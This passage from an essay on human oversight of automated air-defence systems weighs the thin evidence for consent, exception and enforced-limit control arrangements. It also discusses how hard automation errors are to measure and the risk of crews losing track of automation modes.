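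The evidence is weakest for the decisions with the highest stakes. The case for consent over exception rests on small studies of simulated drones, one of which didn't include consent, and the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study didn't try exception. There are arguments for enforced limits and for building in judgement beforehand, but no reported trials of either. The evidence on shifting control comes from a simulation, records from coding agents and a few experiments with drone operators. None of these studies tested all the arrangements on the same raid with the same crews, so the order of preference within a row is a judgement.

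The conditions are also hard to measure. An overall accuracy figure doesn't measure how often the software errs on light aircraft, and a crew can't count errors it never detects. A system could easily seem to belong in a row with rare, detectable errors because nobody had found its other errors.

A real watch would need several rows at once, with consent near the airfield, exception over the sea and no approval for pointing a camera. But Porat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed better when two closely linked tasks had the same level of automation, because they were less likely to lose track of which mode they were in. The tactical director in 2003 lost track of a single mode, so a crew with three would need a display that always shows what will happen to each track if nobody acts.
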